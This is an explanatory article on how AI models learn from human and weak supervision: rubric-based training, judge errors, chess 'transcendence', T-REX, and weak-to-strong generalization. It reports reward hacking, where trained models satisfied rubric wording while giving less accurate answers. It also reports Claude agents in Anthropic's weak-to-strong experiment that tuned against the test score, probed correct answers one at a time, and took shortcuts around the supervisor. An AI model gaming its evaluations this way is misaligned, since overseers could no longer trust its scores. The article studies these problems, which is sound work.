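Experts may predict errors better after seeing what the current model gets wrong. At OpenAI, physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers, and the faults they describe become new criteria. By contrast, removing the model-written pitfalls in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. The researchers suggest that writing useful pitfalls takes human intuition and expertise about likely failures.

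### Meeting the criteria without giving a better answer

A model can also learn to satisfy the wording of a rubric while its answers get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical rubrics with a fairly strong judge, then had three frontier models compare its answers from before and after training. The frontier models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubrics, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% when they weren't.

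On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness. Its answers had become longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The judges were language models and could share a bias, but the usual bias of such judges towards long answers wouldn't explain why they preferred the shorter ones.

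A likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. In a sample of nearly 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria of this kind, and only 8.6% to criteria that checked whether claims were true or penalised unwanted content. Listing what an answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead. Physicians' rubrics in HealthBench were less lopsided (76.1% and 22.5%). Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train with a more balanced rubric, so they can't say how much this would help.

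### Errors by the judge

Even a good rubric needs a judge that applies it correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and with a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they had the three frontier models check the criteria that the policy had just begun to meet, according to its judge. With GPT-4o-mini on medical prompts, all three judged 39% of these criteria unmet early in training and 65% at the end. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

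The wrongly credited answers fell into three groups of similar size. The judge accepted part of a criterion that required several things, credited a point that the answer only implied, or credited a related point instead of the required one. Physicians find such borderline cases difficult too. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, describes plausible answers that omit an emergency threshold or a limit on a medicine.

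In the bicarbonate rubric, one such error would raise a dangerous answer's score from 38% to 51%. An answer that recommends all 780 milliequivalents at once could still meet the criteria for the formula, the patient's data and the test result, which are worth 2.0 of 5.3 points under the fixed weights. It should fail the criterion about the calculation, which also requires the answer to go on to the smaller, safer dose, but a judge could overlook that requirement. Splitting the criterion in two would make the missing safer dose harder to overlook.

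Judges can make errors even when the criteria are clear. In one case from *RubricBench*, a judge noted that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, but chose it anyway for its better explanation. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. A model can raise its score by exploiting the bias.

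Changing the rubric during training makes this harder. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them. They trained models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then used a stronger model to judge answers to separate test questions. For the largest model, removing about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

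In medicine, the best score at any point in training was almost the same with and without dropout (31.5% and 31.2%). Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak, so a developer could get nearly the same result without it by stopping training at the right moment. GPT-4o-mini's scores couldn't be used to find that moment, because they kept rising, but the stronger judge's scores could. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four of their main training runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the frontier models' scores peaked.

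## How a model can become better than the people who trained it

A model can become better than its annotators for four reasons, even though every training signal described so far starts from human judgement. People can judge work they couldn't do themselves, pooling their judgements averages out random errors, one model can learn from specialists in many fields, and a ranking of poor attempts can indicate what a better one would look like.

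### Judging what nobody could produce

Christiano and colleagues proposed learning from comparisons partly for tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but not demonstrate it, such as moving a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape. *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026) gives a recent example. Skilled operators tried to use remotely controlled robots to carry a plate of small tomatoes, stand a marker on its end and pour wine into a glass. They succeeded at most once in ten attempts at each task, but could immediately say what had gone wrong, for instance that the plate had tilted too far.

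The researchers had a coding agent write limits on the robots' movements and revise them after each round of attempts. With these limits, the operators succeeded 70–90% of the time, and robots trained on the recordings succeeded 60–70% of the time on their own. However, the coding agent worked out the likely failures itself, and the limits stayed on when the robots worked alone. The study therefore shows that failures can be easier to describe than to avoid, but not that the robots learned from the operators' descriptions.

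In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used human demonstrations and judgements to train GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. People demonstrated the task about 6,000 times and compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. The best system learned to imitate the demonstrations, then wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one scored highest by a reward model trained on those comparisons. Annotators preferred its answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time, counting ties as half. Nakano and colleagues would not expect imitation alone to exceed 50%, although it might if the model's behaviour were less noisy than the demonstrators'. Annotators preferred the selected answers to those from imitation alone 68% of the time.

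The annotators could check these answers because each one quoted its sources. Without quotations, checking the facts often takes expertise, even with a search engine. The 56% figure comes from the same kind of judgement that trained the reward model, so it shows that annotators preferred the answers, but not that more of them were true. On a separate set of questions about common misconceptions, the system's answers were true 75% of the time, below human performance.

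How far selection can improve a model depends on how often the judge accepts wrong answers. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 5% of the time. With 64 attempts, there is a 96% chance that at least one is correct, and a perfect judge would find it. But a judge who accepts every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones will accept nearly two wrong answers for each correct one. A randomly chosen accepted answer is correct only 34% of the time, and more attempts don't help because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. If the judge accepts only 1% of wrong answers, 84% of accepted answers are correct. With judges like the programmers in Kaufman's study, who accepted about half of the incorrect assertions, selection would raise accuracy only from 5% to 7%.

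Judging answers can also be easier for a model to learn than writing them. A reward model adds no information to the comparisons that trained it, yet using one often works better than training the policy directly on the comparisons. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two methods give the same result under idealised assumptions. But when they trained models to summarise text, using a reward model raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, by 10 to 12 percentage points. A reward model much smaller than the policy worked about as well as one of the same size, which suggests that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write.

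The advantage almost disappeared when the researchers made judging as hard as writing. In one test, the summaries were only two words long, and the reward model added about one percentage point at best. In another, the reward model brought no improvement when the score counted how many words matched a particular human summary in the right order. Judging by that standard requires knowing the human summary, and a model that knows it can copy it out. Swamy and colleagues compared six explanations for the usual advantage and found the least evidence against the idea that judging is easier than writing, but they don't consider the question settled.

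Judging work is no longer easier than doing it when an error is deeply hidden. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that when tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty, evaluators may need a model's help to find mistakes.

### Removing random errors

A model can also surpass its teachers by copying what they usually do and leaving out their occasional mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained small language models to predict the next move in records of human games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or showing them the board. Each model learned only from games by players below a rating cap of 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500.

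The results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks from its predictions. At temperature T, the model raises each move's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales these values to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a temperature near zero makes the model almost always pick the most likely move.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. This put the first model about 500 rating points above every player it had learned from. Under the usual rating formula, a player with that lead would score about 95% of the points in games against the weaker side. The model capped at 1,500 did not surpass the players it had learned from.

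Zhang and colleagues also proved that a low temperature is necessary under their assumptions. A model that perfectly fits its data predicts the average of its players' choices, provided each player is equally likely to have supplied any given move. At a temperature of 1, its expected result is therefore the average of the players' results, which can't be better than the best player's.

For example, suppose players in some position choose the best move 40% of the time and each of six different errors 10% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities are squared, so the best move gets 0.16 and each error 0.01. The model then plays the best move 0.16 / 0.22 of the time, or about 73%. Now suppose instead that 45% of players make the same error, while three other errors have 5% each:

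| Temperature | Best move chosen, six separate errors | Best move chosen, one shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 43% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 24% |
| 0.001 | Almost always | Almost never |

Lowering the temperature works like a vote in which the most common move wins, so it removes scattered errors but reinforces a shared one. In the example with two medicines, weakening the penalty in RLHF strengthened the annotators' shared error in the same way.

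In the chess games, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. Most of the benefit came from relatively few positions, where the gain could exceed 5 points. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonable moves but blunder at different moments.

The researchers suggest that the model trained on players rated up to 1,500 failed because those players' moves varied too little. A 1,000-rated player may resemble a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1,500-rated player may not resemble a 2,000-rated player who does the same. Stronger players' moves did vary less, though the researchers could measure this only in positions that occurred often, mainly openings and endgames. A limit on how well such a small model can play without seeing the board would also explain why none of the three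 models got far past 1,500.

When there are many possible wrong answers, the correct one can be the most common without being given by a majority. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated experts writing on a network of facts about fictional people and places. Each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the experts who knew a fact all gave the same answer, while the others gave many different wrong ones. A preference comparison has only one wrong choice, so annotators have to be right more than half the time.

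Pooling can work even with one teacher. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can surpass a teacher whose mistakes are random, because the model learns what that teacher usually does. But they stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not.

### Combining different experts' skills

Annotators who share misconceptions outside their own fields can still train a model that outperforms each of them, if they mostly write about what they know. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. For two experts, a and b, they prove that it requires:

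average of [(accuracy of a − accuracy of b) × (share written by a − share written by b)] > 0

The average is over the test questions, and the shares are how much of the training text on each kind of question each person wrote. So people who know more about a subject must tend to write more about it.

Suppose a doctor and a lawyer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of medical and legal questions, each scores 60%. If each wrote 80% of the training text in their own field, a model that imitates the text at a temperature of 1 scores 78% (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%). If they wrote equal amounts in both fields, the model scores 60%, the same as each of them. If the lawyer wrote 80% of the medical text and the doctor wrote 80% of the legal text, it scores 42%.

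Abreu and colleagues tested this by dividing their network into 5,000 subjects and giving each simulated expert knowledge of only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts, a model trained on their writing answered almost every question correctly. Accuracy rose as the experts kept more closely to their own subjects.

Preference data meets the same condition when each comparison goes to the person best able to judge it. Data from a website where anyone can vote on anything may not, because people can vote most often on subjects they know little about.

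A harder test is whether a model can answer a question that no single expert could. Suppose one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that person was born. Neither can say where the company's founder was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on single facts from all the experts, plus 80,000 examples of two-step questions that one expert could answer alone. They then tested it on two-step questions that needed facts from different experts:

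| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing from which answers are common | 20% |
| Standard training | 34% |
| Single facts phrased in more varied ways | 37% |
| Writing out the intermediate step | Over 60% |

The model knew nearly all the single facts, so its difficulty was connecting them. Writing out the intermediate step (naming the founder before giving the birthplace) helped because it split the problem into two questions, each of which some expert could answer. Accuracy also rose steadily as the researchers added more training examples.

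These experts were simulated, and in the two-step experiment they never wrote anything false. The questions could be answered by combining two facts. But a patient with both heart and kidney disease may need a treatment that neither a heart specialist nor a kidney specialist would recommend for one disease alone, and combining their usual advice could be dangerous. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

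### Ranking imperfect attempts

Imitating a set of poor performances produces another poor performance, but ranking them can show which direction is better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built a method called T-REX on this idea. It has two stages:

1. Train a reward model to give each moment of a recording a score, so that better-ranked recordings have higher totals. This is the Bradley–Terry model applied to the totals for whole performances.
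2. Use reinforcement learning to train a policy that maximises this learned reward.

Suppose three recordings, ranked from worst to best, show a robot moving forward 1, 2 and 3 metres. A policy that copies the best recording moves 3 metres. A reward for forward movement explains the ranking, and a policy that maximises it will keep going past 3 metres. But if the robot also leaned further forward in each better recording, a reward for leaning explains the ranking equally well, and maximising that reward could tip the robot over.

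Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games. For each game, they used 12 recordings of a partly trained program, which gave at most 66 pairs to compare. They hid the score from the reward model so that it couldn't just read it off the screen. In one version they ranked the recordings by their true scores. In another, six crowd workers watched each pair of recordings and the most common answer became the label. The results for the best of three training runs were:

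| Game | Best recording | T-REX, true rankings | T-REX, crowd rankings | Accuracy of crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

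With true rankings, T-REX beat the best recording in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. With crowd rankings, it beat the best recording in five. Label accuracy doesn't fully explain where T-REX failed. It succeeded in Beam Rider with labels that were only 63% accurate, but failed in Hero even with perfect rankings. With recordings of novice human players, T-REX beat the best novice in three of five games. It scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice had scored 2,600.

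The failures occurred when a learned reward stopped matching the real goal. In Pong, the reward model came to give higher rewards to long games with no clear winner, much as in Christiano and colleagues' experiment. When T-REX trained a simulated four-legged robot on its better set of recordings, the robot covered a distance of 7, compared with 55 in the best recording. The most spectacular success, in Q*bert, was partly luck. The learned reward matched the true score poorly, but the policy learned to repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge, and the game happened to award points for that.

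T-REX doesn't always need people to rank anything. On most of the simulated robot tasks, ranking the recordings by when the program made them worked about as well as true rankings, because the program had generally improved with practice.

Something similar works for language models. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. No person or strong model judged the answers. The 8-billion-parameter model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, about the same as the 63.0 it reached with preference data that relied on much stronger models. In a related experiment, training a model to imitate weaker models' preferred answers lowered its average from 63.9 to 56.1, while training it to prefer those same answers to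 worse ones raised it to 64.5.

The small Qwen model scored 63.1 on a mathematics benchmark where the model in training started at 31.2, so some of the gain could have come from a better teacher. Training on answers from two small Llama models gives clearer evidence. The better of the two averaged 55.5, and the model trained to prefer its answers reached 61.1. Since the small models couldn't demonstrate that level of performance, the preferences may have helped the model make better use of knowledge it already had from pretraining.

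Geng and colleagues also show how far a model can overshoot the preferences it is trained on. They took a model that normally wrote about six bold headings per answer and trained it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two. It then averaged 81 headings per answer, turning nearly every word into a heading. None of the comparisons favored the answer with fewer headings, so nothing in the data limited the number. An expert who prefers slightly more cautious medical answers could cause the same problem, unless the developer also collects comparisons in which the more cautious answer loses.

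Training a model on correctly ranked answers can still make it worse. This happened to the 8-billion-parameter model when it was trained to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers suspect that both answers in each pair were so much better than the small model's own that learning to avoid the rejected one meant unlearning things it already did well.

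### Which routes need experts

Experts matter most when the model searches for answers that its judges will accept, because the search can select answers with errors the judges miss. Pooling annotators' judgments depends mainly on the annotators making different mistakes, so ten experts who trained together could be less useful than ten less accurate people with varied backgrounds. But variety won't help if the annotators are usually wrong.

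| Route | Annotators it needs | What the model can do better |
|---|---|---|
| Judging rather than doing | People who can recognise the errors that matter, often experts | The task itself |
| Pooling | Varied annotators, not necessarily experts | The task itself, or judging answers |
| Combining skills | Experts in each field who mostly keep to it | The task or judging, across more fields than any one expert |
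| Ranking attempts | Anyone who can usually tell which attempt is better | The task itself |

None of these routes gives strong evidence for the hardest claim, that a model is right where even the best annotators are wrong. The two-step questions come closest, since no single expert could have answered them, but the experts collectively supplied every fact. Extrapolating from rankings could in principle go further. Brown and colleagues could tell from the game scores that it had worked in Breakout and failed in Hero. Medicine and law often have no such score, so someone would still have to recognise that the new answer was better.

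## Whether less capable supervisors can improve a stronger model

In many kinds of office work, experts now rate the best models' output at least as highly as a fellow professional's. The main evidence is GDPval, a test that OpenAI built from real deliverables such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. For each task, an expert compares a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons, as Axios reported in *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). By April 2026, GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

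Models do much worse on whole freelance projects. The Remote Labor Index covers commissions in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators compare each result with the one a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional on 6.3% of projects, and Claude Fable 5 on 15.8%. The best score was 2.5% when the test appeared less than a year earlier. Many of the projects require design or 3D software, which current agents operate poorly. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both tests are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that a model could do a whole job. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scored 12% on a harder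 test of technical and professional work, though that score alone doesn't show how professionals would do.

Models are furthest ahead on questions with short, checkable answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Skilled people from outside the field got only 34% right on the full GPQA set, even with a search engine, so their labels would be far less accurate than the model's own answers.

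An expert who writes worse reports than a model may still judge reports well, because errors can be easier to spot than to avoid. But if the expert's judgements are also less accurate than the model's could be, the expert is a weak supervisor. If training on a weak supervisor's labels could only bring a model up to the supervisor's level, human feedback would soon be useless in these fields, or even harmful.

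### Performance gap recovered

Researchers measure how far a model gets beyond a weak supervisor with a ratio called performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The student is a strong model trained on the weak supervisor's labels, and the ceiling is the same strong model trained on gold labels. Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%. The student recovers 10 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5.

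A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that the weak labels worked as well as gold labels. A student that ends up worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR. The ratio doesn't show how large the gap was. With a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling at 80%, a student at 79% also has a PGR of 0.5, although it gained only one point. Even with a PGR of 1, a student at the 80% ceiling still gets a fifth of the questions wrong. Calculating a PGR requires gold labels, so researchers can measure it only on tasks whose answers are already known.

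### Training GPT-4 on a much smaller model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, defined PGR and ran the original experiments at OpenAI. They wanted to know how people could supervise models far more capable than themselves, for example one that writes a million lines of very complicated code. They had no such model to study, so they let a small language model stand in for the human and a large one for the superhuman model:

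1. They trained a small model on gold labels for a task and had it label new examples. It made many mistakes, because it was small.
2. They trained a large pretrained model on those labels. This was the student.
3. They trained the same large model on gold labels to find the ceiling.

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. The team tried three types of task. The first was a collection of 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted into two-way choices. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the best move in a position. The third, reward modelling, used OpenAI's private data from training ChatGPT, and the model had to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred.

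| Task | PGR with ordinary training on weak labels | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often over 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 0.4 for some small gaps | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never over 0.2 | Extra training on text without labels |

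Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every combination of models and tasks. When GPT-4 was the student and the supervisor was at about the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, the student typically recovered about half the gap between the supervisor's performance and its own ceiling on language tasks. But the result for reward modelling matters most for human feedback, because reward modelling is the step in RLHF that learns from annotators. If a weak supervisor predicted 60% of preferences correctly and the student's ceiling were 70%, recovering a tenth of the gap would put the student at 61%. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

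In chess, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap when the supervisor stayed the same. The researchers therefore tried a chain with two intermediate sizes of model. The weak model's labels trained a slightly larger model, whose labels trained a larger one, which then labelled examples for the largest. This helped considerably in chess, but in early tests it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

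The largest improvement came from a confidence loss, an extra training term that rewards the student for giving its own answer a high probability, even when the supervisor's answer is different. Suppose the supervisor gives answer A a probability of 70%, but the student's top answer is B. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 70% for A. If the extra term has half the weight and treats the student's answer as correct, the combined target for A is only 35%, so the student can keep B as its top answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

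The method can also make a student more confident in its own mistakes. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, and it failed on some datasets where larger models did worse even with gold labels. The researchers also compared their methods with gold labels many times during development, which a developer supervising a superhuman model could not do. As a safeguard, they kept GPT-4 and about half the language tasks out of this process until the end.

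### Why a student can outgrow its labels

The usual explanation is that weak labels only have to indicate which of the student model's existing concepts the developer wants it to use, rather than teach it the task. A model trained on millions of discussions of medicine or code has probably already learned something about what makes an answer correct. Burns and colleagues found that, on many of the seven language tasks they tested, five correctly labelled examples in the prompt worked about as well as full training for the largest models, which evidently needed very little teaching.

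On this account, the pattern of a supervisor's errors matters as much as their number. Suppose a student can already tell which of two medical answers is correct and which sounds more confident. Two supervisors each label 100 pairs. The correct answer sounds more confident in 60 pairs, and the wrong answer sounds more confident in the other 40. One supervisor makes careless mistakes on any kind of pair, while the other is easily swayed by confidence.

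| | Careless supervisor | Swayed supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 60 pairs where the correct answer sounds more confident | 42 | 55 |
| Right on the 40 pairs where the wrong answer sounds more confident | 28 | 15 |
| Labels that fit the rule "choose the correct answer" | 70 | 70 |
| Labels that fit the rule "choose the confident answer" | 54 | 80 |
| Accuracy of a student that adopts the better-fitting rule | 100% | 60% |

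Both supervisors are right 70% of the time. The careless one's student recovers the whole performance gap, while the swayed one's student ends up worse than its supervisor, with a PGR of −0.33. Real training isn't a neat choice between two rules, but the example shows why a supervisor's accuracy alone isn't enough to predict what the student will learn.

A third rule, "predict the label this supervisor would give", fits all 100 labels in both cases. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the student would learn this rule, and the PGR would be 0. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy in reward modelling often rose and then fell before it had gone through all the labels once. Stopping training at the peak would have raised the PGR by about 0.05 in reward modelling and 0.15 on language tasks, but finding the peak requires gold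 labels. More weak labels can therefore do harm if the student learns from them to imitate its supervisor.

The student models mostly avoided copying their supervisor's errors, and larger students copied fewer than smaller ones, even though all of them were trained to imitate the supervisor. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large pretrained model may find a small model's errors hard to reproduce. In early experiments with other kinds of weak label, students performed better when the errors were harder to imitate.

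The main reason to doubt that the results apply to human supervisors is that the experiments differ from that case in two important ways, which Burns and colleagues describe. First, a future model will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it will be able to predict very well what a person would say, including their mistakes. Human errors may therefore be much easier to imitate than a small model's. Second, people can already do the tasks in these experiments, and the student model was trained on plenty of text by people doing them well. Knowledge that no human has written down may be harder to draw out with labels.

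### Claude agents look for better methods

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had closed nearly all of the performance gap between two small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with 0.5 billion parameters as the weak supervisor and one with 4 billion as the student, on the task of choosing the better of two chatbot answers. The training data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the test also included answer pairs from two other collections.

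Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. They then set nine agents, each running Claude Opus 4.6, to work on the problem. Each agent could think up methods, train models, send its answers to a server that returned a PGR, and share findings with the other agents. The best PGR was 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

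According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents made much less progress without different starting points. They explored a range of ideas when given only vague suggestions, such as reweighting the data, but soon settled on similar methods when given none. Even then, they still reached almost three times the researchers' score.

The comparison with the researchers was unequal. Two people working eight hours a day would put in about 112 hours in a week, and the researchers were adjusting existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers as often as they liked, so they were in effect choosing methods by their test scores. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model from different random starting points, kept the luckiest and built the next generation on it. Agents also worked out the correct answers to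 individual questions by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. The figure of 0.97 is therefore probably too high, though nobody has measured by how much.

Testing the methods on new tasks gives a fairer idea of their value. The researchers applied two methods that had worked well on chat to checking mathematical solutions and computer code. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The better method had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Its coding score was about double what the researchers had achieved by hand. The other method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. It relied heavily on the judgements the strong model made before any training, which were much less accurate for code.

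### One method, step by step

One of the agents' methods combines the weak supervisor's labels with the strong model's own opinion, giving each more weight where it seems more reliable. It resembles Dawid–Skene in estimating reliability without an answer key, but it estimates this separately for each comparison:

1. Ask the strong model, before any training, which of two answers is better. Use several wordings and both orders of the answers, then record its average preference and how much that preference varies.
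2. Estimate how likely the weak supervisor is to be right on each pair. The estimate depends on how confident the supervisor is, how firm and stable the strong model's preference is, and whether the two agree.
3. Combine the two opinions with Bayes' rule to get a probability that each answer is better, and soften the probabilities that look doubtful.
4. Train the strong model on these probabilities instead of on the original labels.
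5. Use the trained model's predictions in place of its earlier opinion, recalculate the probabilities and train again. Do this twice.

Suppose the strong model gives answer A a 70% chance of being better than answer B, but the weak supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor is right about 60% of the time on pairs like this one, the combined probability for A is 61%, so the strong model's choice stands. If the supervisor is right 80% of the time, the probability for A falls to 37%, and the label changes to B.

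This method had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. The researchers also tried it at production scale, using Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own data on which answers people found helpful. Their best attempt improved the result by 0.5 points, which could have been due to chance. They found that the untrained model's preferences between production answers were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for those preferences too simply, since the model had to reply with a single letter and had no room to reason. They tried only one method at this scale, so the result doesn't rule out success with another. But the result fits their wider observation that the agents tended to find tricks that suited the particular models and data they had.

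A simpler method did surprisingly well on the chat task, with a PGR of 0.68, about three times the researchers' score. It first trained the student on only the half of the labels that the supervisor was surest about, then on all of them with smaller adjustments.

Some of the agents' shortcuts bypassed the supervisor. In mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and instructed the strong model to choose it. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Anthropic disqualified these entries because they provided no evidence about learning from weak labels. Outside an experiment, though, running code is an excellent way to check it, and a developer who can do that doesn't need a weak supervisor.

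A legitimate method with a PGR of 0.93 also relied heavily on the strong model. It searched the model's internal activity for a pattern that separated better answers from worse ones. The pattern didn't show which group was better, so the method used the weak labels to identify the better group. It also used them to decide which examples to trust and to give the student some initial training. The student then improved further without labels by learning to give confident answers that didn't depend on the order of the options.

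### Training without a supervisor

If weak labels mainly point to knowledge that a model already has, it may be possible to do without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, an earlier study with the same lead researcher, had models label their own training data. Their method looks for a set of labels that makes sense as a whole, by maximising this score:

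score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others, and α sets how much this counts toward the score. Contradictions are labels that can't both be right, such as saying that A is better than B and that B is better than A. Without a penalty for contradictions, the model could get a high score by giving every example the same label.

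Wen and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of opposing claims, one about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. To avoid contradictions, exactly one claim in each pair must be labeled true. A model that has learned what "harmless" means can more easily predict that correct code is more harmless than cheating when it is given the label that honesty is more harmless than lying, so labeling both of these claims true scores highest.

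Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method builds one up gradually. It starts with about eight examples labelled at random. At each step it picks an example, has the model predict its label from those already chosen, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps ones that lower it, though less often as the search goes on. It can return to earlier examples, which limits the harm from wrong starting labels. Even when all of them were wrong, accuracy on one task fell only moderately.

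The researchers then trained Llama models on the finished labels and compared them with models trained on other labels:

| Task | Gold labels | Crowd labels | GPT-4o's labels | Self-generated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Telling true answers from common misconceptions | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
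| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The self-generated labels worked almost as well as gold labels on the three tasks that had gold labels, and better than crowd labels on the fourth. The crowd labels were at a disadvantage because only one person judged each training pair, while the test used the majority view of four people. A model trained on several labels per pair might have done better.

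The self-generated labels contained mistakes, but these did less harm than random ones. When the researchers added random errors to gold labels until they were only as accurate as the self-generated labels, models did substantially worse with them. The researchers suspect a model's own labels, including the wrong ones, fit its understanding of the task better. Larger models also gained more. On common misconceptions, self-generated labels fell moderately short of gold labels for a model with 8 billion parameters, but did about as well for one with 70 billion.

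The method can't discover what a particular person wants. The researchers built a set of poem comparisons in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The model did no better than guessing, because its idea of a good poem didn't involve the sun. A hospital's policy on when to refer a patient could pose the same problem. A model can't work out such a policy from general medical knowledge, so someone who knows it has to provide labels or instructions.

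### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues also used a version of their method to train a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model labelled which answer was more helpful, harmless and honest in each of 5,000 pairs. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses in its products. They then trained one assistant with each reward model.

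The two assistants had similar average scores, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. The researchers suspect that the human labels were more accurate in mathematics and coding, where answers are clearly right or wrong. This would fit the evidence that people with relevant training help most in finding hidden errors, but the study doesn't report the annotators' qualifications.

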